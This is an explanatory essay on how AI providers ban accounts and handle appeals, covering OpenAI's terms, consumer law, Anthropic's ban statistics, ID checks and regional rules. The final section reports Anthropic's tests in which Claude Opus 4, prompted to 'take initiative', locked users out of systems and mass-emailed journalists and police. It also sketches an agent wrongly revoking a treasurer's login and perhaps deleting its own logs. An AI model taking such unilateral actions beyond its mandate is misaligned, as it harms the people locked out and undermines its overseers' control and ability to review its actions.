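A third wave of complaints began around 7 November 2026, and OpenAI admitted no fault. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified and noted that most of the people involved said they had received no email. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) recounted the case of a Pro subscriber whom OpenAI accused of being linked to an account it had closed earlier. He appealed and denied ever having another account, but he could hardly have made a stronger case because he didn't know which account OpenAI meant. OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later.

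Many of the November bans may have been correct. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, listed the groups that seemed most affected, including people who had resold free API credits, shared a subscription, or used a tool that turns a Codex login into an API for others. OpenAI's terms forbid account sharing and reselling. But some users insisted that they had done none of this, and one said he only used the free version to read academic papers.

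机器之心 suggested that OpenAI might have been cracking down on resale and on distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Other possible explanations were OpenAI's new limits on how many paid accounts could share a device or card, and the new usage policies due on 20 November. 机器之心 acknowledged that it was guessing, and 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no total. The November reports therefore can't be counted with the mistaken suspensions of June. 机器之心 also recalled that OpenAI had banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering and restored the account with an apology 11 days later, so a ban could be reversed even outside a mass repair.

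### What OpenAI promises its users

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. They let OpenAI suspend or terminate an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, that the law requires it, or that the person's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. The last ground is very wide, and the words "if we determine" make OpenAI's own conclusion the test, at least on a first reading.

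OpenAI promises notice before it closes a free account that has been idle for over a year, and 30 days' notice before it raises a subscription price. It promises no notice, before or after, to users it suspends for breaking a rule. In its moderation policy, described in the first section, it says only that it "may notify" them.

OpenAI's promises about appeals are inconsistent. It added a right to appeal to its terms in November 2023, according to Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (2023), and the current terms still let users appeal. In its moderation policy, OpenAI says it "may reassess" the decision, which leaves it free not to. In its help centre, it says its team "will review your request", and the third-party archive ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI's usage policies as saying "we will work to make things right".

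A user would prefer to rely on the help centre, but the terms say they are the entire agreement about the services, apart from terms for specific services. OpenAI could therefore argue that a help page is information and not a promise. Even the firmest version doesn't specify who reviews the appeal or what that person looks at.

Payments to OpenAI are non-refundable "except where required by law". OpenAI promises a refund for unused services if it discontinues a product, but not if it wrongly terminates a customer. Under its *Service Credit Terms*, it may cancel prepaid credits without a refund when someone tries to sell or transfer them. OpenAI's *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription* tells people who subscribed on the web to begin by logging in to the account, which a banned user can't do. In *ChatGPT Pro account deactivated during second month of subscription without specific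 explanation*, a user complained that he couldn't cancel his subscription either, and feared that OpenAI would keep charging him.

Users own what they type and what ChatGPT produces for them, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its terms that they can retrieve it after a ban. It also declines to guarantee that content won't be lost. OpenAI support sent rvarella to the company's Privacy Portal for a copy. The user who received two incompatible refusals had already tried the portal, where he got a message that his account was deleted or deactivated and a referral back to the help centre. Data protection law gives some users a separate right to a copy.

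On 5 June, OpenAI emailed the people it had wrongly suspended and repaired their subscriptions, which was more than its terms required. It deserves credit for this, but the terms would not entitle customers to the same treatment in another incident.

### How other services' terms compare

OpenAI's terms are fairly typical. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. It used 59 questions to assess 21 documents, in the versions available to EU consumers on 6 November 2025.

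Two people annotated each service separately. In 57 instances only one of them recorded a piece of information, and in 29 they recorded different things. A colleague with experience of legal terms settled these disagreements with each pair. So many disagreements among trained readers suggest that an ordinary customer has little chance of working out the terms alone.

None of the six companies guaranteed that its service would be available or stable, even to paying customers. All of them gave 30 days' notice of new terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. All made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, although the company controls the model that produces the outputs. All could suspend or terminate users for violations, without saying which violations would lead to which penalty. Anthropic could also degrade the service, but did not explain what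 that meant. Only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered the possibility of human intervention in a suspension or termination.

The finding that bears most directly on bans is that the terms make users responsible for outputs. An innocent question can produce an answer that breaks the rules, and under these terms the answer counts against the user, who cannot see the filter that flagged it or the hidden instructions that the company added to the question. A company needs some rule of this kind because people deliberately coax models into producing forbidden material, but it could limit the rule to users who tried to get that material.

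Pandit and colleagues read only documents that formed part of the contract, so they left out help pages that might have answered some of their questions. Several companies, including OpenAI, changed their terms or policies soon afterwards. In a preliminary check, the researchers found that many of the problems remained, and OpenAI's 2026 terms for users outside Europe are consistent with that finding.

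Vague rules add to the difficulty. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers, including xAI, and found that Anthropic's prohibitions were the most detailed and that DeepSeek's and Google's were much less so. A long list is more restrictive, but it helps a banned user work out what went wrong.

### Unfair terms in European law

Under EU law, a company can't rely on every term that a consumer has clicked to accept. Under Article 3(1) of the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. An annex lists examples of terms that courts may, but need not, find unfair.

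Pandit and colleagues apply three of these examples to AI services. Item 1(b) covers terms that limit a consumer's rights when the supplier fails to perform, 1(k) covers changes to the service without a valid reason, and 1(m) covers a supplier's power to decide whether the service conforms to the contract. They conclude that the terms are potentially unfair and that authorities should investigate, but this is not a court ruling. They are more definite about DeepSeek, which subjects European consumers to Chinese law. DeepSeek also sends disputes to Hangzhou, as Davidson and colleagues note.

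Their analysis focuses on quality and changes to the service, but it also applies to bans. A provider that takes a month's payment and then wrongly locks the customer out has failed to perform the contract, so item 1(b) could apply to a term that denies compensation. Item 1(m) also covers an exclusive right to interpret the contract. A company claims something close to that right when its own finding of a violation is enough for a ban.

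Two other items in the annex deal directly with termination. Item 1(f) covers terms that let a supplier end the contract at its discretion when the consumer cannot, or keep money paid for services it has not yet supplied. Item 1(g) covers terms that let a supplier end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, "except where there are serious grounds for doing so". Phishing is surely a serious ground, so a provider could fairly easily defend banning a fraudster immediately. But it would struggle to justify keeping the rest of the translator's subscription fee after banning her over a novel.

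European users have separate terms from OpenAI, so a European court would examine different wording from the clauses quoted above. Consumers also have to learn that the directive exists and that somebody will enforce it. Pandit and colleagues note that Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak concluded in 2016 that the terms of Google, Facebook and Twitter were unlikely to pass the directive's test, partly because those companies could end contracts unilaterally. Much the same complaints now apply to AI services.

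### Suing in America

American courts are readier to enforce standard terms. But California law, which governs OpenAI's contract, allows a court to refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, roughly one that is far too one-sided and that a company imposed unfairly. It also requires each party to use its discretion in good faith. A banned user could argue that OpenAI breaks that duty if it upholds a suspension after learning that the underlying record was false. She would have a much weaker case if OpenAI made an honest mistake and promptly corrected it.

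She would probably have to argue this before a private arbitrator, because OpenAI's terms replace most lawsuits with arbitration. Users can opt out, but only within 30 days of creating the account or of a change to the arbitration terms, when few are thinking about a ban. Anyone who doesn't opt out must send OpenAI a notice and allow 60 days for an informal settlement before starting arbitration. This process is reasonable for a refund dispute but useless to someone with a deadline tomorrow. Small claims cases are exempt from both the 60-day process and arbitration, and small claims court is the obvious place to recover a few weeks of subscription fees.

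The terms also exempt requests for court orders to stop abuse of the service. Either side may use that exception, but in practice it helps OpenAI, which might want to stop a hacker quickly. It doesn't cover a user who wants a quick order restoring her account.

OpenAI's terms also forbid class actions, even though a mass suspension is nearly ideal for one, because a single fault causes many losses that are each too small to justify a lawyer's time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against class-action waivers in many consumer contracts, so a direct challenge to OpenAI's waiver is unlikely to succeed. The terms do allow similar claims to be batched if 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file them within 90 days of each other. One arbitrator then hears up to 50 of the claims together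 for a single set of fees.

A user who wins a claim against OpenAI might not recover much money. As far as the law permits, OpenAI excludes liability for lost profits and lost data, and caps other liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Under these limits, a translator paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and nothing for losing a client. There is good reason for a cap, since a company charging $20 a month can't insure every customer's business, but it also weakens OpenAI's incentive to prevent wrongful bans.

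No court appears to have ruled yet on a banned user's suit against an AI company. Customers have, however, sued claiming they received less than they paid for. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* reports a subscriber's claim that Anthropic's expensive plans provide far less usage than it advertised. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* describes a proposed class action accusing Perplexity, an AI search company, of cutting services partway through fixed-term subscriptions.

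In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user out of his ChatGPT account, the only known order about access to a particular account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on the lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the user's delusions and helped him harass his former girlfriend. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and a member of its safety team judged the ban a mistake and reversed it the next day. If that is right, the automated ban was justified and the human reviewer made the dangerous error. A company that fears such lawsuits will be slower to reverse bans, including wrong ones.

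A Brazilian case about a messaging service gives a closer idea of what a wrongly banned user might win. In TJDFT's *Acórdão Nº 2131820*, the appeal court of Brazil's Federal District heard from a firm whose WhatsApp Business account the provider had wrongly blocked. A lower court had ordered the provider to reactivate the account, and the firm appealed to get compensation as well. It lost because it had not produced even minimal proof of lost profits or shown any concrete damage to its reputation. A freelancer who loses an AI account would face the same problem, and the invoices and messages she needs as proof might be stored in that account.

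## Anthropic's published figures on bans and appeals

OpenAI has not published how many accounts it wrongly suspended in June 2026, but Anthropic reports twice a year how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. Its figures begin with the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the latest, published in July 2026, run to the end of June. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded counts.

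| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
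| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The percentages are approximate because someone banned on 29 June may not appeal until July. Anthropic also doesn't separate suspensions from terminations, or paid accounts from free ones.

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and appeals rose by nearly the same factor. Successful appeals rose about 25-fold, so an appeal in early 2026 was roughly three times as likely to succeed as one a few months earlier.

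### The unexplained jump

Anthropic gives no reason for the increase on its transparency page, and none of the obvious explanations fits well.

Anthropic may have changed which bans it counts. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which restricts who can use Claude and where. But the 1.45 million bans already appeared under this broader description, which Anthropic repeated word for word in July.

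Fake accounts are another possible explanation for the bans. Several Chinese AI companies have used them to distil Claude into their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba, 5,380 to Moonshot, more than 1,500 to Xiaomi and 273 to Zhipu. Its earlier *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000. Even if Anthropic banned all of these accounts between January and June, they would total about 32,000, or 0.3% of the roughly ten million bans. The published cases are only examples, so the real number of fake accounts could be far higher, but nothing published brings it near ten million.

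Child abuse material accounts for even fewer of the bans. In the half-year, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American organisation that collects them from technology companies. If each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up about 0.1% of the total. Anthropic divides the reports by how it found the material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. A similar breakdown of the bans would probably answer the question.

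Anthropic tightened its enforcement in 2026, but too late to affect these figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations in August and September, according to the company's S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

It is also possible that somebody used scripts to register millions of throwaway accounts. If so, the share of bans appealed should have fallen sharply, because few people would appeal the ban of an account they made in seconds. If 10 million of the banned accounts were throwaways and nobody appealed those bans, the owners of the other 1.4 million would have filed all 398,000 appeals. That is an appeal rate of 28%, when the rate had never been above about 5%. Unless whoever ran the scripts also automated appeals, many of the additional bans must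 have hit people who wanted their accounts back.

The higher success rate of appeals is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at noticing them. It may also have begun banning more people for reasons they can easily disprove. For example, an adult banned after being mistaken for a child can send in a passport.

### How many bans were wrong?

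In October 2026 the figures spread widely in China. 凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) called appeals practically useless, since about nine in ten failed, and concluded that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than let one offender through. It assumed that most people who appealed were heavy users who relied on Claude for work, but Anthropic publishes nothing about who appealed. The low success rate could mean either that most of the appealed bans were correct or that reviewers were careless.

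Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its bans, but that figure is much too low to use as its error rate. It excludes innocent users who never appealed, perhaps because they gave up, switched to a rival or never saw the notice. It also excludes those who lost their appeals because the reviewer relied on the same faulty record as the original decision. However, some of the 42,000 overturned bans may have been correct, since a few offenders probably persuaded reviewers to reinstate them.

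If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million, would be mistakes. Someone who has lost two years of work has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with 500 other accounts, which suggests that this estimate is too high. But reviewers also miss some mistakes, which suggests that it is too low.

Very different error rates can produce the same published numbers:

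| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bans that are wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Accounts wrongly banned | 228,000 | 1.14 million |
| Share of those owners who appeal | 30% | 10% |
| Appeals from wrongly banned owners | 68,400 | 114,000 |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 61% | 37% |
| Bans overturned | about 42,000 | about 42,000 |

In both columns, the rest of the 398,000 appeals come from people whom Anthropic banned correctly, and those appeals fail. An outsider can't tell from the totals alone which column is closer to the truth.

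Anthropic could estimate the share of its bans that are mistaken by auditing a random sample. Experienced reviewers would re-examine, say, 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans, regardless of whether anyone had appealed them. They would find about 40 mistakes if the error rate were 2%, and about 200 if it were 10%. If they found 200, the true rate would very probably be between 8.7% and 11.3%. A larger number of bans would not require a larger sample, because the precision depends almost entirely on how many bans the reviewers check.

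The audit's accuracy would depend on how well reviewers could recognise a mistaken ban. They would need the underlying evidence and, in unclear cases, an explanation from the account's owner. Anthropic should report how many cases they couldn't decide. It should also draw extra samples of bans on paying customers and of bans made on each ground, because a low average error rate could hide a classifier that is nearly always right about spam but often wrong about fiction.

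### Why a good classifier can produce so many false flags

Most people who use an AI service don't abuse it, so even a tiny error rate among them produces a lot of false flags. Imagine a service with 200 million accounts, of which 1% are abusive. Its classifier catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the legitimate ones. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's transparency page doesn't give the equivalents for Claude.)

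- Abusive accounts flagged: 2 million × 95% = 1.9 million
- Legitimate accounts flagged: 198 million × 0.5% = 990,000

The classifier flags 2.89 million accounts, and 990,000 of those flags, or 34%, are wrong. The company could truthfully announce that 99.5% of its legitimate users had no trouble, even though a third of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. Confusing these two percentages is known as the base-rate fallacy. The base rate here is the 1% of accounts that are abusive.

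If 10% of the accounts were abusive, the same classifier would flag 19 million abusive accounts and 900,000 legitimate ones, so under 5% of the flags would be wrong. A signal that works well on new accounts from a network full of spammers may therefore work badly on long-standing subscribers.

The company could raise the threshold for a flag. Suppose this cuts false flags by 90%, to 99,000, but the classifier now catches only 80% of abusive accounts. The number that escape rises from 100,000 to 400,000, which may be acceptable for spam but very dangerous when the abusers are trying to build weapons. Alternatively, the company could keep the sensitive classifier and check every flag before acting on it. If the second check clears 90% of the legitimate accounts and none of the abusive ones, about 5% of the resulting bans are wrong. The second check has to use different evidence from the first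 to do this well, and human reviewers cost money.

The same arithmetic is a reason to treat suspension and termination differently. A company might reasonably pause an account for an hour on a flag that is wrong a third of the time, but closing accounts permanently on such a flag would be reckless.

### Appealing and getting data out

Banned Claude users appeal by logging in at claude.ai, where one screen shows the appeal form and the options to export their data or delete the account. Anthropic shows the form only to logged-in users. This stops strangers from filing appeals about other people's accounts, but users who have also lost access to the email address or Google account they sign in with have no obvious way to reach the form.

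A ban does much less damage when users can still log in and download their data. Mark, the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, lost years of family photos and videos when Google disabled his account. People banned from Claude's Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans can download their data without asking support.

Anthropic has a good reason to restrict some exports, because an unrestricted export could return phishing messages to a fraudster. But the restriction depends on the accusation that an innocent user is trying to disprove. If a classifier misclassified the translator's thriller as a real bomb plot, she could lose both her account and the translated chapters. Until it decides her appeal, Anthropic could give her everything except the flagged conversation.

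A developer who exports old conversations still has to move any product that ran on Claude to another company's model. All banned users can delete their accounts, though doing so before the appeal is over would presumably be unwise, since the appeal form requires a login.

### Bans on whole organisations

When Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, members can ask for a review themselves. The restricted-account screen lists each organisation on hold with a "Request a review" button beside it. Anthropic doesn't ask members to explain anything before pressing the button, which is sensible because an ordinary employee rarely knows what a colleague did. Its instructions don't mention any way to export the organisation's shared work during the hold.

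Anthropic sometimes deliberately targets whole organisations. In its September 2026 threat report, it says it tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts at once. Single bans often fail to keep users out. After Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A platform that gave virologists at military institutes covert access to Claude was back within days of a ban in May.

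Banning a whole organisation works less well when the organisation is itself a victim. In one case, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential its software uses to reach Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic had to stop the attacks, which from outside would have looked like the company's own work. Cancelling the stolen key would stop the criminals as surely as banning the company, while letting its employees keep working.

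*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post, cites reports of companies that lost Claude across the organisation and suggests that access, appeals and billing may not stay in sync. A business could then keep paying during a hold for seats that nobody can use. The post is weak evidence that this happens often, but a company that relies on Claude would do well to ask Anthropic about it before signing a contract.

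Organisation-wide bans also make the published totals harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't define "account" on its transparency page, so a ban on a firm with 500 employees might count once or 500 times. The totals may also include thousands of bans on a single fraudster.

### Identity checks

Anthropic asks some users to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask when users try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user photographs a physical government-issued document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona runs the check and stores the images, which Anthropic can view when it reviews an appeal.

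Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital IDs or temporary paper documents. This makes forgery harder, but it will also exclude some honest people, such as someone whose only current ID is a temporary paper one. Users get several attempts and can contact Anthropic through a form if they all fail.

Some checks are random, but signs that somebody is reselling Claude, or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, can also trigger one. Anthropic bans accounts that fail to verify. A user who was checked at random and submits a blurry photo can probably just try again, but the consequences can be very different for someone who was already under suspicion, perhaps without knowing it.

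People can also pass the check and still lose their account. Anthropic lists the same grounds for this as for its other bans, plus being under 18.

### Regional rules and Russian passports

Anthropic's regional rules cover more than a user's location. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that three groups may not use its services:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
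- companies registered in an unsupported region, and their employees, even when those employees are abroad;
- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions directly or indirectly hold a controlling stake.

Russian media reported the rule about employees as a new ban starting on 12 November 2026. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's policy page and found them identical.

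The location rules are meant to prevent serious harm. In the threat report, Anthropic describes a researcher in an unsupported region who routed his connection through American servers and used Claude to plan work on making bird flu spread more easily among mammals. If location checks were easy to evade, they would offer little protection against such people. But the rules also shut out millions of people who only want help with their code or homework, and no appeal can restore an account whose owner lives in Russia.

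The bans in Russia itself fit this policy. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that users there began losing their accounts on 1 October. They included a Yandex executive and a subscriber who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. The subscriber may have had no right to the service, but Anthropic had accepted his payments throughout. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic estimated in its S-1 that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It therefore loses income when it enforces the rules, which is some reason to doubt that it bans paying customers casually.

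Complaints from Russians living abroad are harder to judge. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country, who used Claude for work. He wrote on Reddit that Anthropic charged him for his subscription and banned him two days later, immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. Another user could still export his chats, but his appeal failed.

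Many of these users concluded that Anthropic was banning people for being Russian. Anthropic's published policy contains no such rule, and the company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza wrote about them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible. Some people with Chinese passports have passed the ID check, although China, like Russia, is an unsupported country.

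The timing of the bans doesn't show whether passports led to them, because suspicious activity can itself trigger an identity check. The man in New Zealand may have used Claude on a trip home to Russia, worked for a Russian company or connected through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Anthropic might then have had grounds for suspicion before it saw his passport. He had no way to find out whether that was the case or whether its systems had mistakenly treated his Russian passport as proof that he was in Russia.

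A user in Georgia published the email he received from Anthropic, though nobody has independently confirmed its authenticity. It said that Anthropic's automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" that violated its usage policy and that its team had reviewed them, but it didn't specify a signal or a violation. If the problem was his location or employer, the email also pointed him to the wrong document, because those rules are in the Supported Region Policy. He might then have spent his appeal defending his conversations when he needed to show where he lived.

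A passport is poor evidence on that point because it shows citizenship, while Anthropic's rules for individuals depend on where they are and whom they work for. A visa, a lease or a letter from an employer would be much better evidence, but Anthropic's identity check does not accept them.

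## When the AI itself ends a conversation or locks a user out

Anthropic bans accounts, and its model, Claude, can end an abusive conversation while leaving the account open. An AI agent that manages a computer system can revoke someone's access to that system. A provider can also suspend the personal agent a user relies on to send email and place orders, leaving its tasks unfinished.

### Conversations that Claude closes

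Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps on 15 August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), Claude may close a chat if the user asks it to. Otherwise, it may do so only as a last resort, when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a productive exchange seems unlikely. Anthropic directs Claude not to close a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. People in crisis can also be abusive, and the chat may be the only help immediately available to some of them.

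The user can't send any more messages in a closed conversation, but her other chats keep working and she can start a new one immediately. She can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so someone who loses her temper at the fortieth message of a planning session can go back to the thirty-ninth and keep nearly everything. If the closure surprises her, Anthropic asks her to click a thumbs-down or the "Give feedback" button. This reports a possible fault, but it isn't an internal appeal, because Anthropic doesn't promise to review the closure or reopen the chat. That seems acceptable because the private interest, in the terms of *Mathews v. Eldridge*, is a minute or two of the user's time.

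Closures also seem to be rare. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke one, but Claude kept chatting. A single attempt is weak evidence, and a published count of closed chats would be much better.

Anthropic's main reason for the feature is the possible welfare of the model. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, such as writing sexual content about minors or helping to plan terrorism. It also showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with real users who sought harmful content. When testers let it end conversations with simulated users, it tended to end the harmful ones. Anthropic does not conclude that Claude suffers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, says the company is unsure whether Claude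 is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally.

The feature is therefore defended as a precaution. If Claude has welfare, the feature spares it something bad, and if not, a few rude users lose a few minutes. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, objects that the precaution could backfire. "Claude" can mean the trained model, which continues to exist whatever any one user does, or the instance running in a single conversation. If the instance has interests, letting it end the conversation may mean letting it end its own life. But every conversation stops at some point, usually because the user leaves, so the objection seems to apply to chatbots in general at least as much as to this feature.

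Anthropic has since extended the feature to Claude Code, its coding agent. Ending a conversation there could be more disruptive because the agent may be halfway through changing a program. The developer would have to check which changes it had finished and explain the rest of the job in a new session.

### The rule against cruelty to Claude

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced that abusing its models would also break its rules. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) set 12 November as the start date. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and Anthropic's statement that it is meant for extreme cases "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing remain allowed.

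Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave no precise threshold. A reviewer can judge from the transcript whether abuse was sustained, but the transcript may not show its purpose. Suppose the translator asks Claude to play a prisoner so that she can try out an interrogator's lines in English. After two hours the transcript is full of threats and humiliation. Her purpose is legitimate, and the exception for dark creative themes covers it, but a classifier given only the last 20 messages might not detect it.

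Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company ban people for cruelty to Claude, whether or not it plans to do so. The new wording on cruelty doesn't mention bans, as Sood (2026) observed in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, but the policy's general enforcement clause covers every rule in the document. Under that clause, Anthropic can warn users, or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access, if it suspects that they may have violated the policy. Sood also cited a reply on X from the account of "Edwin from Claudedevs", which said that closing chats would remain the primary response. Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it might ban repeat offenders.

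A ban would be much worse for the translator than a closed chat. She would lose all her conversations and her paid plan, and she could not just open a new chat. She could appeal, and perhaps export her work while she waited.

Developers' position is less certain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that closing chats is the primary response on Claude.ai and Claude Code, but the rule covers all of Anthropic's products and services. The policy also binds people who use Claude through another company's app. If customers of a companion app repeatedly torment a character that runs on Claude, Anthropic may have to act against the developer's API account, holding the developer responsible for abuse it took no part in.

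A company that takes its model's welfare seriously has a reason to sometimes go beyond closing a chat. A user can start another one within seconds, so closing chats does little to stop somebody who does this 50 times a day for fun. But the original argument depended on the precaution being a minor burden. A ban would impose a large and certain loss on someone with two years of work in the account, to prevent an uncertain harm to Claude. Slowing the account down for a day, which the policy also allows, would be a better next step than suspending it.

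Anthropic should also say whether closed chats count towards a ban. A mistaken closure hardly matters if they don't, but if they do, it goes on the user's record and the feedback button is no longer an adequate way to dispute it.

### Agents that revoke access

A chatbot that ends a conversation withdraws only its own replies. An agent with administrator rights can shut people out of systems that belong to them. Anthropic described this behaviour in 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with it.)

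Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quotes the passage. Anthropic tested the model in scenarios where users were committing egregious wrongdoing, the model could run programs and change settings through a command line, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's messages) included something like "take initiative". In these conditions the model would "frequently take very bold action". It sometimes locked users out of systems it could reach, and it also sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement with evidence of the wrongdoing.

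The passage describes tests and reports no lockout of a real customer. It also gives no rate, so "frequently" could mean a third of the runs or nearly all of them. Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read in the system card of a new generative AI model* also quotes Anthropic as saying that the behaviour was not new, although Opus 4 seemed more willing than earlier models to take initiative. Anthropic has replaced Opus 4 several times since, so a result from 2025 can't show how often its current models would do the same. Anthropic advised users to be careful with instructions that invite this kind of initiative in ethically questionable situations. That is sensible advice, but the person who writes the instruction may not be the person who loses access.

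Imagine a sailing club whose secretary uses her own Claude subscription to run an agent on the club's server. She gives it administrator rights and tells it to take initiative in sorting out the club's financial accounts. The agent finds monthly payments to the treasurer, concludes that he is stealing, and disables his login. In fact, the club is repaying money he lent it to buy a boat.

The treasurer has nowhere obvious to appeal. He isn't Anthropic's customer, so he has no account from which to reach its appeal form. Even if he had one, Anthropic doesn't control the club's server and couldn't restore his login. He could write to the agent, but it made the decision, and it might well discount his denial because a thief would also deny it. The secretary can restore his access quickly, but she wrote the agent's instruction and may be reluctant to admit that it caused the trouble. The right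 person to hear his appeal is someone who has authority over the server but did not set the agent to work, such as the club's chair.

Responsibility is less clear. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users promise that the actions they direct Claude to take will not break the law or other applicable terms. This works well when a user tells an agent to spam a forum. But the secretary never told her agent to lock anyone out, and it is debatable whether telling it to "take initiative" counts as directing everything it did next. From the treasurer's point of view, the secretary gave the agent its powers and should answer to him first, whatever she may later be able to claim from Anthropic.

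The chair can review the decision only with a good record of it. She would need:

- the instructions the agent had received, and from whom;
- the files it had read before it acted;
- the exact command it ran, the time, and the login it used;
- the reason it gave at that moment;
- the treasurer's permissions before the change, so that she can restore them;
- any messages it sent to other people about him.

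These records make the mistake easy to find, because they show that the agent had read the bank statements but not the loan agreement, which was in another folder. Without them, the chair has only an accusation and a denial. She also shouldn't rely on an explanation the agent writes afterwards, because a language model can produce a convincing reason for almost anything. The server should keep its own log where the agent can't edit it, since an agent that can disable a login may also be able to delete the record of doing so.

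The club could prevent most of the harm by limiting what the agent may do alone. There is a case for letting it act quickly in an emergency, such as when an intruder is deleting files at three in the morning and the club could lose all its files before the secretary wakes up. The agent could then block the login for an hour and alert two people, and the block would lapse unless one of them confirmed it. A suspected theft that has gone on for months can wait until the morning. In either case, a person should approve any email to the police or a newspaper, because an accusation is harder to undo than a login block.

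Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes a general point that supports this arrangement. It says people usually trust the judgment of a person or system as far as they have insight into its intentions and abilities, through direct checks or a track record. An agent that has managed a club's accounts for a week has almost no track record there, so the committee has little reason to let it decide who may log in.

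### When a provider suspends a personal agent

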